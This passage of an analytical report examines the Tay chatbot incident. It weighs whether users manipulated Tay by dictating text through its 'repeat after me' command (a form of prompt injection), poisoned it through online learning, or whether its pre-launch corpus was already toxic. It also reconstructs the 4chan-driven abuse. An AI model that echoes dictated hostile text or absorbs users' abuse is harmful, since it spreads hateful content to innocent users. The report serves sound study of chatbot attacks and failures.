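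Even if Tay did use AIML, that would not show that it couldn't learn from users. ALICE itself did not learn from users unsupervised. Wallace thought people were too untrustworthy to teach a bot directly, and reported that many deliberately tried to sabotage it with false information, so a human editor had to decide what went in. Other AIML bots could be taught directly. Worswick's collection in Square Bear includes a file that lets a user type "learn the sun is hot", after which the bot answers "the sun" when asked what is hot. *AIML 2.0 Working Draft* (Wallace, 2014) provides for bots that store new rules during a conversation. Nor would a few scripted rules show that "Microsoft's Tay has no AI", as Thomas titled his next post.

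Ottenheimer was more confident in Thomas's evidence than it justified. He wrote on flyingpenguin that Thomas had reverse-engineered the bot and proved the analysis true, and called the result "scientific proof that AI was not compromised". Thomas had drawn an inference from comparing Tay's public behaviour with that of a different program.

### Poor testing or poor design

Thomas concluded that the root cause was poor software quality assurance, the work of finding and preventing defects as a program moves from development to release. He distinguished this from penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to test its defenses. In its apology, Microsoft had described an oversight about one specific attack, and Thomas took this to mean that the company blamed itself for too little testing against trolls. Exploring Possibility Space argues that the failure was more basic, because somebody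 should have noticed the rule and removed it before release, whether or not they were thinking about trolls.

I find the distinction useful only if the command was a leftover.

If Microsoft's writers had added "repeat after me" as a game, a tester would have typed the phrase, seen Tay repeat the next message, and passed the feature. Tay would have been working as designed, and the designers' mistake would have been to include the feature on a public account that anyone could address. Only a tester who thought like a hostile user would have objected, so this diagnosis is roughly the one Microsoft gave.

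Makers of much more modest bots already expected hostile users. A later edition of Worswick's list, *Free AIML Files from Mitsuku Creator Square Bear a.k.a. Steve Worswick*, includes a file that warns abusive users five times and then bans them temporarily. Worswick had also written a fake administrator's menu because a surprising number of users tried to "reformat" his bot, and he suggested having the bot give hints about the password. Since users were trying such things, a real hidden command was unlikely to stay hidden for long.

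Thomas also wondered whether the project had any engineers dedicated to quality assurance, since it came from Microsoft Research and not from a product group. But Microsoft had built Tay together with the team behind Bing, which is a product. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, test results, procedures or organisation charts, and was extrapolating from the public evidence and his own experience with corporate software teams. He wrote that he might be wrong and that he hoped somebody would produce contrary evidence.

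Ottenheimer also assumes an answer about the command's origin when he calls it a "backdoor". In security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system that avoids the normal checks. The echo command gave users control of one tweet at a time, and if it was a game, nobody had meant to hide it. Ottenheimer admits to using the term "liberally". He also writes that the backdoor allowed attackers to preprogram Tay's brain, which contradicts his own argument, because nobody had programmed anything if Tay posted the dictated words once and never used them again.

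### The tweets that nobody dictated

Dictation explains the most notorious kind of tweet very well. Users chose the words, so the tweets could be as fluent, specific and vile as they liked, whatever Tay's own abilities. Users could also start dictating within minutes of hearing about the command. Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, made a related point in Inverse's *Did Microsoft's Tay Fail the Turing Test*: "Most humans would not just repeat after you, everything you said."

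But Tay plainly had other ways of producing replies. In a private conversation with Inverse, it answered political questions eloquently and referred to the shackles of the "mannnnn". Presumably nobody at the magazine had dictated those answers. The part of the program that generated them could also have generated offensive ones, using either its pre-launch corpus or what users had said to it that day.

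The echo command doesn't settle whether Tay also learned from users. Reason (2016) called the command a poorly conceived piece of programming, but also claimed that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. It supported the second claim with a Microsoft developer's promise that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it, and did not trace any phrase from one user's messages to Tay's replies to another. The claim could still be true, and showing that users dictated many of Tay's other remarks would not be evidence against it.

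The view cannot explain Tay's unprompted tweets, such as the Gervais reply, which both bloggers discuss. Ottenheimer dismisses it as an illogical sequence that The Guardian had to stretch to find. Thomas accepts that nobody dictated it and thinks Tay generated it from a large corpus. That is a reasonable guess, but it means that Tay had a system for composing sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the title of his later post.

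Thomas can make this concession because he claimed only that dictation was the main cause of the worst cases. Exploring Possibility Space states that persistent trolling can poison a social bot. To support his stronger claim that the abuse had nothing to do with learning, Ottenheimer would also need to explain the exceptions, and he doesn't.

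## The view that Tay learned from the people abusing it

Learning from users could explain the tweets that dictation can't. Many of the journalists who covered Tay that week, and several of the experts they called, thought this had happened, and they had some good reasons.

### Why people believed it

Microsoft had more or less said that Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Before the launch, Kati London told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". The launch page qualified this claim with "for you", but London's statement, as BuzzFeed News quoted it, did not. London may only have been repeating the slogan, but people could naturally conclude from it that Tay would learn from everybody. Fortune (2016) called the bot an experiment in "real-time machine learning".

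Reporters also found offensive tweets that nobody seemed to have dictated. Fortune described Tay's racist and sexist messages as responses to users' questions, and both Business Insider and The Verge distinguished some of the offensive tweets from the copied ones. Tay was friendly in the morning and praising Hitler by night, after talking with a great many people. This suggests that Tay learned from them, but the questions had also changed, and few of the early ones are likely to have been about Hitler.

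The best support for this view comes from XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which did learn from its users. Yongdong Wang, who led the Microsoft group behind it, wrote in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* that after 18 months, 26% of the data in XiaoIce's core chat software came from its own conversations with people, and that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". Zhou and colleagues report that by May 2018 the team had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from XiaoIce's conversations, and that XiaoIce took 70% of its responses from them.

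That is online learning as this report defines it, because what one person typed could affect what XiaoIce later told another. Microsoft was proud of XiaoIce and, according to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), based Tay on its technology.

However, neither Wang nor Zhou and colleagues say how soon a conversation became available for reuse, so the delay could have been minutes or months. Spread evenly over 18 months, Wang's 26% comes to about a twentieth of a percentage point per day, and Tay was public for 16 hours.

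### Stored text that comes back

People who said that Tay "learned" had at least four different mechanisms in mind, and each would have required something different of Tay's design.

The simplest version of this view is that Tay saved pieces of users' text and recombined them in later replies. Paul Ford, a writer and programmer, stated this as fact on Ftrain, as did Kristian Hammond in MIT Technology Review, but neither gave a source.

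In Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Dennis Mortensen, the head of the scheduling-assistant company x.ai, thought it likely that Tay drew on a "living corpus", to which the system kept adding new data, including users' exact conversations with the bot. The article presented this as an inference from Microsoft's public description and from XiaoIce. Mortensen argued that a bot meant to chat about the weather or current events can't rely on a fixed store of text, because today's news isn't in it.

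This is a good argument that Tay needed fresh data, but the data didn't have to come from the people talking to it. XiaoIce had a separate database of topics, which its team filled from popular internet forums and updated periodically, according to Zhou and colleagues. Tay could have kept up with the news the same way without storing what its users typed.

In the notation used earlier, reuse means that the shared part of the system grows with each saved message *m*, so that *S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {*m*ₜ}. Tay would have needed a connection from live conversations to the shared store, an index that took in new text within hours, and filters that let the abuse through, but it would not have needed any training. A single stored line would have been enough to do damage if someone later sent a message that matched it.

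XiaoIce is an example of such matching. The program saves conversations as pairs of messages and replies. The engineers filter out pairs that contain personal details or inappropriate content, or that don't suit XiaoIce's character, and index the rest. When a new message arrives, the program searches for similar messages, retrieves up to 400 candidate replies, and ranks them.

Suppose Tay worked this way without an effective filter, and Maya used "repeat after me" to dictate that penguins make terrible landlords. The log would then contain that sentence twice, as Maya's message and as Tay's reply. Tom might get it back if he mentioned penguins or landlords, but would be unlikely to get it if he asked about a film. Suppose the program also saved pairs the other way round, with Tay's line as the message and the user's next line as the reply. The penguin sentence would then be stored as a reply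 to Tay's promise to do its best, and Tom might receive it after telling Tay that he would do his best in an exam.

Tay could therefore have learned from dictation. Russell Thomas believed this at first, but then he looked for examples of reuse and found none. With this design, however, the abuse would have resurfaced mainly in replies to messages like the ones that introduced it. Someone with a large archive of Tay's tweets could look for that pattern.

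### Hammond's objection to the word

Hammond thought that "AI", "learning" and "smarter" were all inappropriate terms for Tay. He argued that it was difficult to call a statistical process of cutting up and reassembling strings of words "learning", because Tay had no idea what it was saying. He noted that developers could block certain terms, stop Tay from learning from a single user, keep newly learned material out of its public tweets, or have a person check its output, but none of these would fix what he saw as the root problem. He wanted a bot with just enough knowledge to recognise when somebody was trying to game it.

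One reply is that it makes no difference to the person Tay insults whether Tay understood anything. If Tay stores Maya's abuse and repeats it to Tom, the engineers have to remove it from the database. They need a word for how it got there, and "learning" is the usual one. Even Hammond used it when he listed the fixes.

But his objection does point to a real difference between a program that only stores and rearranges text and a trained model. The first can return what people put in, whole or in pieces, while the second may pick up a tendency and express it in words nobody gave it. Evidence that Tay was not the first kind is therefore not always evidence that it was not the second. Thomas's search for reused text could have detected a program of the kind Hammond described, but it might have missed a model whose general tone had become nastier.

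### Retraining on new conversations

In the retraining version of this view, Microsoft's software used the day's conversations to adjust a model's numerical settings. Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, told TechRepublic that Tay started using trolls' patterns when it "started training on" them. He compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar that picks up bad words without knowing what they mean.

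Retraining Tay would have taken Microsoft much more work than storing text. The engineers would have needed a process that collected new messages, trained the model on them and deployed the updated model, all within the day and with nobody checking the result. The new messages would also have had to outweigh the model's earlier training.

How much the abuse could have changed Tay depends heavily on the training procedure. As an illustration, if Tay's pre-launch corpus held 10 million exchanges and half of its roughly 96,000 exchanges on Twitter were abusive, the abuse would make up about half a percent of the combined data. If Microsoft retrained the model on all of that data and weighted every exchange equally, this seems too little to change Tay's character, though it might be enough on a narrow subject that the older data hardly mentioned. If the software instead trained Tay on each new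 message as it arrived, recent abuse could have had a much larger effect.

BuzzFeed News also reported that Tay had absorbed racist remarks as part of its learning process, until it began to "regurgitate them on her own". This could mean either that Tay was retrained on the remarks or that it reused stored text. But BuzzFeed News said many of the most glaring examples followed the "repeat after me" pattern, which suggests that Tay was repeating users' words on request.

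Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the article, combined the two explanations again in a radio interview, WRVO's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi*. He said that Tay took on the personality of what people put into it, but that some of its most awful output came from users who got frustrated with asking questions and made it repeat things instead. He added that AI is supposed to learn "unsupervised", which he took to mean without a programmer hovering over it. In machine learning, the term normally means learning from data that nobody has labelled with correct answers. Engineers can train a bot this way months before launch, so the term doesn't show that the bot learns from its users while it is running.

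### Memory and mimicry

The two remaining mechanisms would have left the shared system unchanged. One is per-user memory, which The Next Web (2016) took "smarter" to mean on launch day. It is the only mechanism for which Microsoft described a specific feature, the user profile. Per-user memory couldn't have made Tay abusive to strangers, but it could have produced misleading screenshots if someone spent an hour feeding Tay an insult, then asked an innocent question and posted only the answer.

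The other is imitation of the current conversation. TechRepublic reported that Tay "started mimicking her followers", which could describe a bot that reads the last few messages and replies in a similar way. XiaoIce kept a working memory of this sort, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, was empty at the start of each session and filled with what both sides said.

Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, gave TechRepublic the best-known version of the learning view. He said that Tay's behaviour "was to be expected", because a system designed to learn from its users will come to reflect them. His explanation could describe any of the four mechanisms. He was also reasoning from Tay's advertised design, and he didn't cite any tweet or log showing that Tay worked that way.

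His comparison with Watson, IBM's question-answering system, fits a different explanation better, because Watson started swearing after it learned the Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, not after people abused it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Wired that Tay was a case of "garbage in, garbage out", which is true whether the garbage went in before or after the launch.

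### How Tay became the standard example of data poisoning

By 2019, writers had mostly stopped hedging. Oscar Schwartz wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) that Microsoft planned to let Tay discover patterns of language in its interactions and copy them in later conversations. He described the "repeat after me" function, but said Tay had also "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted.

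This is the clearest statement of the learning view, and Schwartz supported it with Tay's reply to the question about Ricky Gervais. To show that Tay had learned that reply from trolls, he would have needed an earlier message in which a troll supplied the idea or the wording, and he doesn't mention one.

Schwartz's article then became a main source for people who catalogue attacks on AI. The 2020 entry on the *Case Studies Page* had two sources, his article and Peter Lee's apology. The current ATLAS record, which MITRE last revised in August 2025, keeps both and adds only two entries from databases of AI failures. One of those databases, the AI Incident Database, reprints press coverage, including Schwartz's article in full.

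The wording also suggests that MITRE relied on Schwartz. Both contrast Tay with older chatbots that followed "pre-programmed" scripts. Schwartz wrote that Tay internalised language and repeated it unprompted to someone who had asked innocently, and MITRE writes that Tay's "internalization" of language caused that language to be "unpromptedly repeated" to "innocent users".

MITRE's current record could be better evidence than the article because, unlike the 2020 version, it lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident. If Microsoft employees supplied the account from what they knew of Tay's design, it would deserve a lot of weight. But nearly everything in it was already in Schwartz's article, and an insider would probably have added something, such as how often Tay trained or which data the attack had altered. "Reporter" may mean only that Microsoft had publicly acknowledged the incident.

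MITRE classifies the "repeat after me" step as persistence, the security term for keeping a foothold in a system after the first intrusion. Whether Tay retained anything from that step is disputed. If the command copied a sentence once and then discarded it, it gave the attacker no foothold.

Security textbooks repeat the story with even less support. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, the opening chapter of a guide for software developers, states that Microsoft designed Tay to turn users' messages into training data. Its source for Tay's goals is a launch-day TechCrunch article that repeated Microsoft's promise that the bot would get smarter. Its account of the failure closely follows Schwartz's, including the phrase "pre-written material provided by professional comedians".

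The chapter classifies the attack as both data poisoning and prompt injection. Prompt injection means using crafty input to make a language model do something its makers didn't intend, and it describes "repeat after me" better than data poisoning does.

eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, part of an open textbook, tells students that malicious users manipulated Tay's learning process within 24 hours. ISACA's *Subverting AI's Intellect*, written for auditors and security managers, lists Tay among real-world examples of poisoning. Neither offers new evidence about how Tay worked.

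In December 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines* still presented Tay as a case of deliberately poisoned training data, citing one news story from 2016. It also warns that troll farms could fill the web with false material that later models would train on. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns text that developers collect before they release a model. If Tay is an example of this, the users who talked to it on 23 March did not poison its training data.

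### The source for the claim about retraining

Only one of the papers appears to give an account of Tay's training that has an academic source. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues write in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020) that Microsoft kept Tay's training conversations in a database, added every new conversation to it, and had the model train itself each time. This would make Tay an online learner in the fullest sense. The paper was posted online again in 2025, so readers may mistake it for recent research.

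Rivas and colleagues cite Neff and Nagy for this claim, but Neff and Nagy don't report it. They study communication, and they wanted to know how people perceived the bot. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and sorted the reactions into two broad themes, Tay as a victim and Tay as a threat. The tweets are useful evidence of what the public believed about Tay, but they can't show how it worked. Neff and Nagy state near the beginning that their goal is not to show "the inner workings of Tay" or to explain why it became antisocial.

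Neff and Nagy write in passing that Tay learned from Twitter users, and that both Tay and XiaoIce could store and search "conversational scenarios" to rank possible answers. Rivas and colleagues may have taken the database in their account from that passage. Neff and Nagy rely for the technical details on Wang's article, which is about XiaoIce. Wang wrote that XiaoIce had added to its store of conversations over 18 months, but he did not write that its model retrained itself after every conversation.

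The statement about Tay's training therefore comes from a Microsoft manager's article about a different chatbot. That article doesn't mention retraining after each conversation, which is the most important part of the statement. Rivas and colleagues may have inferred it or misread their source.

Other parts of their paper also raise doubts about it. They quote Lee on the "lot of filtering" that Microsoft had built into Tay, then write that Tay had no filter to decide what it should learn. They describe Tay as going from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times they print beside those two tweets are more than 12 hours apart. They also write that Tay quickly learned abbreviations such as "ppl". Microsoft had built Tay to sound like a young American online, so it could probably use them before anyone spoke to it.

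### What the view takes from Microsoft's publicity

Supporters of the learning view have shown that Tay posted offensive replies that users had not dictated. XiaoIce also shows that Microsoft could build a chatbot that reused the public's conversations. Both facts make it quite plausible that Tay learned from the people abusing it, more plausible than Davi Ottenheimer allowed when he wrote that the AI was not compromised.

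Yampolskiy, Schwartz and the textbook writers have not shown that Tay reused conversations within its first 16 hours, or that any of the offensive replies came from text that users had supplied that day. For the claim that Tay learned this quickly, they rely on Microsoft's promise that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. That promise was advertising and set no timetable, but they all treated it as a description of what Tay did that day.

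Hammond at least knew that the source of each tweet was missing. He ended his article hoping that Tay would come back to answer questions on Reddit and explain where each one had come from.

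## The view that the offensive material was in Tay before launch

In March 2016, the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay was "toxic before human contact". He thought Microsoft had built Tay from text that was already offensive, and that many of its worst tweets came from material it had before launch. He found a likely source for one of these tweets. He also thought it "entirely possible" that Tay had done no online learning at all.

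Merity accepted that users had dictated some tweets, and called the echo command a trivial way to attack Tay. He said the same of its picture feature, which had only a few remarks about faces, so users could look for a picture that made one of them offensive. (Tay described a selfie of Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed the chatbot, as the "cougar in the room", according to an article on Microsoft's site.) His main argument is about the unprompted tweets, which dictation can't explain.

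### The month-old reply

Merity shows a reply from Tay that looks witty, followed by a tweet from about a month earlier. He says that Tay was "literally duplicating" the older response.

The joke existed before the public could talk to Tay, so the simplest explanation is that Microsoft had collected it for the pre-launch corpus. Twitter users often copy each other's jokes, so somebody could also have repeated it to Tay on launch day, and Tay could have stored it and used it on someone else. But somebody would have had to tell Tay that particular joke within a few hours, and somebody else would then have had to say something that the joke answered. The corpus explanation only requires Microsoft to have collected public tweets, an obvious source for a Twitter bot. The match is therefore good evidence that this one reply came from the corpus.

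If Microsoft took the joke from that tweet, it was still collecting text a few weeks before launch. A bot with such a recent corpus could discuss February's news without learning anything from its users, which weakens Dennis Mortensen's argument that Tay needed a "living corpus". But the tweet may have been a copy of an older joke, so we can't date the corpus from it.

The match alone doesn't show whether Tay used retrieval or generation. It is also weak evidence about Tay's other replies. This one was witty rather than offensive, and a corpus can contain good jokes without being toxic. To support his title, Merity needed older matches for the offensive tweets, but this is the only pair he published. He wrote that anyone who analysed the replies that got the most attention would "likely find that most of them are almost exact repeats", but he gave no list or count.

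### Answering with old tweets

If Tay used retrieval, it could have been offensive from its first minute online. *Emulating Human Conversations using Convolutional Neural Network-based IR* (Prakash, Brockett and Agrawal, 2016), which appeared three months after Tay, describes a Microsoft retrieval chatbot that drew its replies from Twitter. The paper does not present this chatbot as Tay, but it shows how a retrieval chatbot works.

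The dataset contains 17.62 million pairs of tweets and replies collected from 2012 to 2015. Like XiaoIce, the bot looks for stored messages similar to the user's and ranks the replies to them.

The bot's apparent personality comes from the people who wrote the stored replies. Prakash and colleagues limited each collection of replies to one time zone, so when asked about dinner, the bot mentions an okra curry to users in India and a yellow curry to users in Thailand. In one sample conversation, it gives its birthday as 25 June, presumably the birthday of some Twitter user.

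A bot like this will be offensive if an offensive reply gets past the filters, but it can also give offence with a harmless reply to a hostile question. "Yes, he does" is fine if somebody asks whether your brother likes football, but not if they ask whether a named celebrity hates a named religion. Prakash and colleagues used the celebrity exchange as an example of what they tried to prevent.

One of Tay's most notorious replies could have come from an exchange stored before launch. New America reports that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up", with a clapping emoji. Tay may have found this in a Holocaust denier's tweet. But somebody could equally have written it about a rumour or the plot of a film, in which case a filter that checked the stored exchange would have had no reason to remove it.

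Retrieval can also explain why Tay seemed to get worse during the day. The user's message determines which part of the store the bot searches, so someone who asks about Hitler gets what Twitter users once told each other about Hitler. The answers would get nastier as the questions did, even if the shared system *S* did not change. Merity added that with so many tweets in a day, people were almost certain to find any insulting reply that Tay could give.

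### Composing a reply from training text

Merity, who guessed that Tay used generation, thought it probably resembled the system that Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, had built at Google the year before with a recurrent neural network. Such a network keeps a running numerical summary of the words it has read, and each word it chooses for the reply affects the next choice. The probability of a whole reply *r*, made up of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, given the message *x*, is

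P(*r* | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

During training, software adjusts the network's numerical settings to make the replies in the training text more probable. If the engineers then stop training, users can change the network's input but not its settings.

In one experiment, Vinyals and Le trained their network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each line as a reply to the one before. When they asked it what was immoral, it answered, "the fact that you have a child". This answer was fairly probable given the subtitles, and no user had taught the network to give it.

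Merity described such answers as "in essence movie quotes". Vinyals and Le stressed that their model did not look up answers, and that most of the questions they asked it did not appear in the training data. They could both be right, because a model can answer a new question with a line from its training data.

If engineers trained the same network on Twitter conversations in which people often answered a celebrity's name with abuse, it would learn that abuse was a probable reply to that name. It could also combine familiar pieces into a new insult. Russell Thomas interpreted Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais this way on Exploring Possibility Space. He thought Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism from a large corpus and wrongly attached them to Gervais. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same sentence structure to say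 that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". A search of older tweets might find no match for such a sentence even if all its ideas came from the corpus.

Vinyals and Le also found that their network had no consistent personality. It replied that it was a lawyer when they asked about its job, and a doctor when they asked what it did. Tay was inconsistent too. The Verge found that Tay had both praised and disparaged Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, and that nobody had dictated either reply. A corpus written by people who disagree would produce such contradictions whether Tay retrieved its replies or generated them. The contradictions fit less well with the idea that users had converted Tay to a set of beliefs.

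The duplicate that Merity found fits retrieval better than his own guess. Vinyals and Le admitted that their model gave only short, simple and sometimes unsatisfying answers. Prakash and colleagues wrote that generated replies could be bland, and preferred to retrieve real ones because they might be more vivid. A network can reproduce a training sentence exactly, which Merity called "overfitting", but a bot that looks up its replies is more likely to produce a witty line that repeats an old tweet.

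### What XiaoIce suggests about Tay

XiaoIce also relied heavily on retrieval. Yongdong Wang wrote in Nautilus that his group had built it on top of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He explained that when two people are chatting, a similar conversation may already have taken place, and "we just have to find it". He was describing XiaoIce shortly before Tay, which the Bing team also helped build.

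According to Zhou and colleagues, the stored exchanges that XiaoIce searched in 2018 came from its own conversations and from social networks, public forums and news comments. For each message, a recurrent neural network also composed up to 20 candidate replies, and a search of sentences from public lectures and news quotations supplied up to 400 more.

A ranking program then scores every candidate on how well it fits the message, the earlier conversation and XiaoIce's character. XiaoIce picks at random from the candidates that score above a threshold, which helps explain why it can answer the same question differently each time.

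If XiaoIce finds no suitable candidate reply, or if the user's message contains improper content, it uses what Zhou and colleagues call an "editorial response". Tay's launch page used the word "editorial" for material its staff had written. The shared word is weak evidence that the two programs had similar parts, since "editorial" is also an ordinary word for written content.

Zhou and colleagues also compared retrieval with generation by a neural network. Human judges rated replies from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.87 for retrieval alone, 0.40 for the network alone and 1.09 for the two combined. The judges gave two thirds of the network's replies the lowest rating. Microsoft's network was still this weak on its own in a 2018 paper, so the company probably did not rely on generation alone for Tay in 2016.

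Two weeks before Tay's launch, *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (Vanian, 2016) reported from a talk by Peter Lee that XiaoIce was powered by deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Prakash and colleagues used deep learning to rank replies that people had already written, so its use in XiaoIce does not show that the bot composed its own sentences.

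A comparison with XiaoIce also supports Merity's view about the corpus. XiaoIce eventually took most of its responses from its own past conversations. When Tay launched, it had no public conversations to draw on, only whatever Microsoft had kept from its user studies. A Tay built like XiaoIce would have had to take almost all its conversational data from the internet, and Zhou and colleagues say internet data most needed quality control. Tay would therefore have been more exposed to other people's abuse than XiaoIce was.

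But XiaoIce reused its conversations, which is some evidence against Merity's suggestion that Tay did no online learning. If Microsoft copied XiaoIce's whole design, Tay would also have reused its conversations, after whatever delay XiaoIce had.

Microsoft has not been consistent about this reuse either. According to Tumbokon's *5 things you need to know about Microsoft's Chinese girlfriend chatbot Xiaoice*, Yao Baogang, who managed the program in Beijing, told a newspaper in 2015 that the company stored users' questions but then deleted them. "We don’t keep any of the data", he said. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's account of XiaoIce's growing store of conversations. Yao may have meant only data that could identify a user, or the policy may have changed. Either way, we can't infer much about what Tay kept from a general assurance by Microsoft about chat data.

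I think Tay was probably built around retrieval, given the evidence from XiaoIce, the Bing team's involvement and Merity's duplicate. The finer details of XiaoIce are much harder to apply to Tay, which spoke another language and drew on different public data. Zhou and colleagues also described XiaoIce after Microsoft had developed it for two more years. One important part, which detects users' feelings and intentions, only came out in July 2018.

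### The anonymous "search engine" comment

The commenter on Exploring Possibility Space who called Tay a search engine also claimed to have left Microsoft Research over the project's direction. Nobody can verify any of this, and even if it is true, the design may have changed after the commenter left.

The comment supports Merity's view less than it seems to. The commenter wrote that Tay was no more to blame than Google would be for an offensive result after a "googlebomb". In a googlebomb, many people link to a page using a chosen phrase so that Google shows the page to anyone who searches for that phrase, which changes the data Google draws on. If the comparison holds exactly, Tay's users changed its data too, and the offensive material wasn't all there before launch. But the commenter may have meant only that a search engine doesn't understand what it returns.

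Thomas found the comment believable, but wondered whether the technology was "maybe autocomplete". Autocomplete predicts the next words, so it is closer to generation. Thomas had no inside knowledge, and the comment is too vague to settle the matter.

### Whether filtering would have removed it

Microsoft said on the launch page that it had filtered Tay's public data. Merity asked sarcastically whether a filter for swearing had been "out of scope". The question was probably unfair, since Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed that Tay had some vulgarity filters. But filtered data can still contain a lot of offensive text.

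Prakash and colleagues filtered their 17.62 million pairs down to 9.56 million. Among other things, they removed replies that contained people's names and any pair with adult, politically sensitive, or ethnic and religious content. Even so, they wrote that a separate component had to detect and handle hostile questions. Their paper came out after Tay, so they may have been this careful because of what happened to it.

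Automatic filters also missed a lot of offensive material. *Conversational AI* (2018), a paper about Amazon's Alexa Prize competition for chatbot builders, reports that classifiers detected 90% of the profanity, but only 70% of the racially offensive replies and 40% of the insulting ones. If 1% of the replies in a corpus of 10 million were racially offensive, a filter that caught 70% of them would leave 30,000 in place. The paper also recommends checking each reply just before the chatbot gives it, because a harmless exchange can become inappropriate out of context.

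Merity thought Microsoft should at least have removed anything that discussed Hitler from the training data. If Microsoft did this thoroughly, Tay's unprompted tweets about Hitler would be hard to trace to that data, which would weaken Merity's explanation and make it more plausible that Tay learned from users. But the company never said which subjects it had removed.

Thomas found a rule that gave Tay a prepared response about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in video gaming that began in 2014. Microsoft had evidently anticipated some of the subjects trolls would raise. But such a rule only works for subjects someone listed in advance, and it doesn't change the underlying corpus.

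Somebody with a good Twitter archive could test Merity's claim much better than he did by searching for the wording of every surviving offensive tweet that nobody had dictated in posts from before 23 March 2016. They would need to run the same search on tweets of similar length that ordinary people posted that day, because short phrases often have older matches by chance. Far more matches for Tay's tweets would be strong evidence for a toxic corpus, and for retrieval in particular. Few matches would count against retrieval from Twitter, but Tay could still have generated new insults from old text, or taken them from another website.

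## How organised the abuse was

Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on a "coordinated attack", and many later accounts repeat the phrase. The day after the launch, Walker doubted that the abuse was coordinated. He accepted that some of the abusers might have worked together, but he agreed with a Twitter user who wrote that "it doesn't take coordination for people to post lulzy things at a chat bot". Walker thought outsiders constantly mistake the spontaneous activity of a subculture for an organised conspiracy.

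Part of this disagreement is about what "organised" means. In a planned attack, people agree on a target and a method and then act together, so we would expect to find posts that hand out phrases or set a time, and many accounts sending Tay the same thing. A shared trick takes much less planning, because one person finds a weakness and publishes it, and everybody else uses it however they like. People can also copy each other without instructions, if they see a picture of an outrageous tweet and try to get Tay to write a worse one.

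### The order of events

The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, who pieced it together from tweets and from threads on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Anyone can post there without registering or giving a name. Thomas put the first thread about Tay at 11:00, the discovery of the echo command at about 16:50 and the first instructions for using it at 16:55. He didn't give a time zone, which matters because the bot was online for only 16 hours.

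Know Your Meme puts the first /pol/ post at about 2 pm Eastern time, which is 11 am Pacific. Tay's first tweet supports reading the site's times as Eastern. The number in the tweet's web address encodes its time of posting, 12:14 UTC on 23 March. That is 8:14 am in New York, exactly the time Know Your Meme gives for the tweet, so Thomas was using Pacific time.

| Pacific time | Eastern time | Event |
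|---|---|---|
| 5:14 am | 8:14 am | Tay's first tweet |
| 11:00 am | 2:00 pm | First thread about Tay on /pol/ |
| About 4:50 pm | About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user discovers the echo command |
| 4:55 pm | 7:55 pm | Somebody posts instructions on /pol/ |
| 9:20 pm | 12:20 am | Tay's last tweet |

Tay had therefore been talking to the public for nearly six hours before /pol/ took an interest, and nearly six more passed before anyone found the command. Users of /pol/ had the instructions for only the last four hours and 25 minutes, a little over a quarter of Tay's time online. If Thomas's times had been Eastern, users would have had the instructions for almost seven and a half hours.

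### Six hours without a method

The title of the first thread, "Tay - New AI from Microsoft", reads like a news item. According to Know Your Meme, users began posting screenshots of their conversations with Tay almost immediately. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots, taken from Kik and GroupMe as well as Twitter. Many of the messages users sent Tay repeated the board's stock themes, such as praise of Hitler and support for Gamergate. Thomas read this thread and the ones that followed. He thought the users were provoking Tay more or less at random, and saw no sign that any of them knew how it worked.

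IEEE Spectrum describes a more deliberate effort, in which a 4chan post shared a link to Tay and encouraged users to inundate the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The article doesn't quote the post or give its time, so it is unclear whether this post opened the first thread or came later. A single post could have both announced the new bot and invited people to abuse it.

A self-described participant gives this version some support. In 2017 they wrote on Wikipedia's *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016), the discussion page for its article, that a growing number of 4chan users had a "consensus" to wreck the bot. This is an anonymous recollection from a year later, so it deserves little weight. Even if it is accurate, a growing consensus sounds more like a mood that spread through the board than a plan made beforehand.

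The most persistent effort may have been about Gamergate. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports "a sustained effort by some" to teach Tay to support it. At one point Tay told a user "i think i do", apparently in agreement. Later it gave different people nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate, and the newspaper suspected that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. If so, a few employees with access to Tay's rules overrode what a group of users had spent hours trying to teach it.

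The users spent the afternoon trying different messages on Tay and showing each other its replies. This doesn't look like a planned attack, since people with a plan would presumably have had a method.

### Five minutes from discovery to instructions

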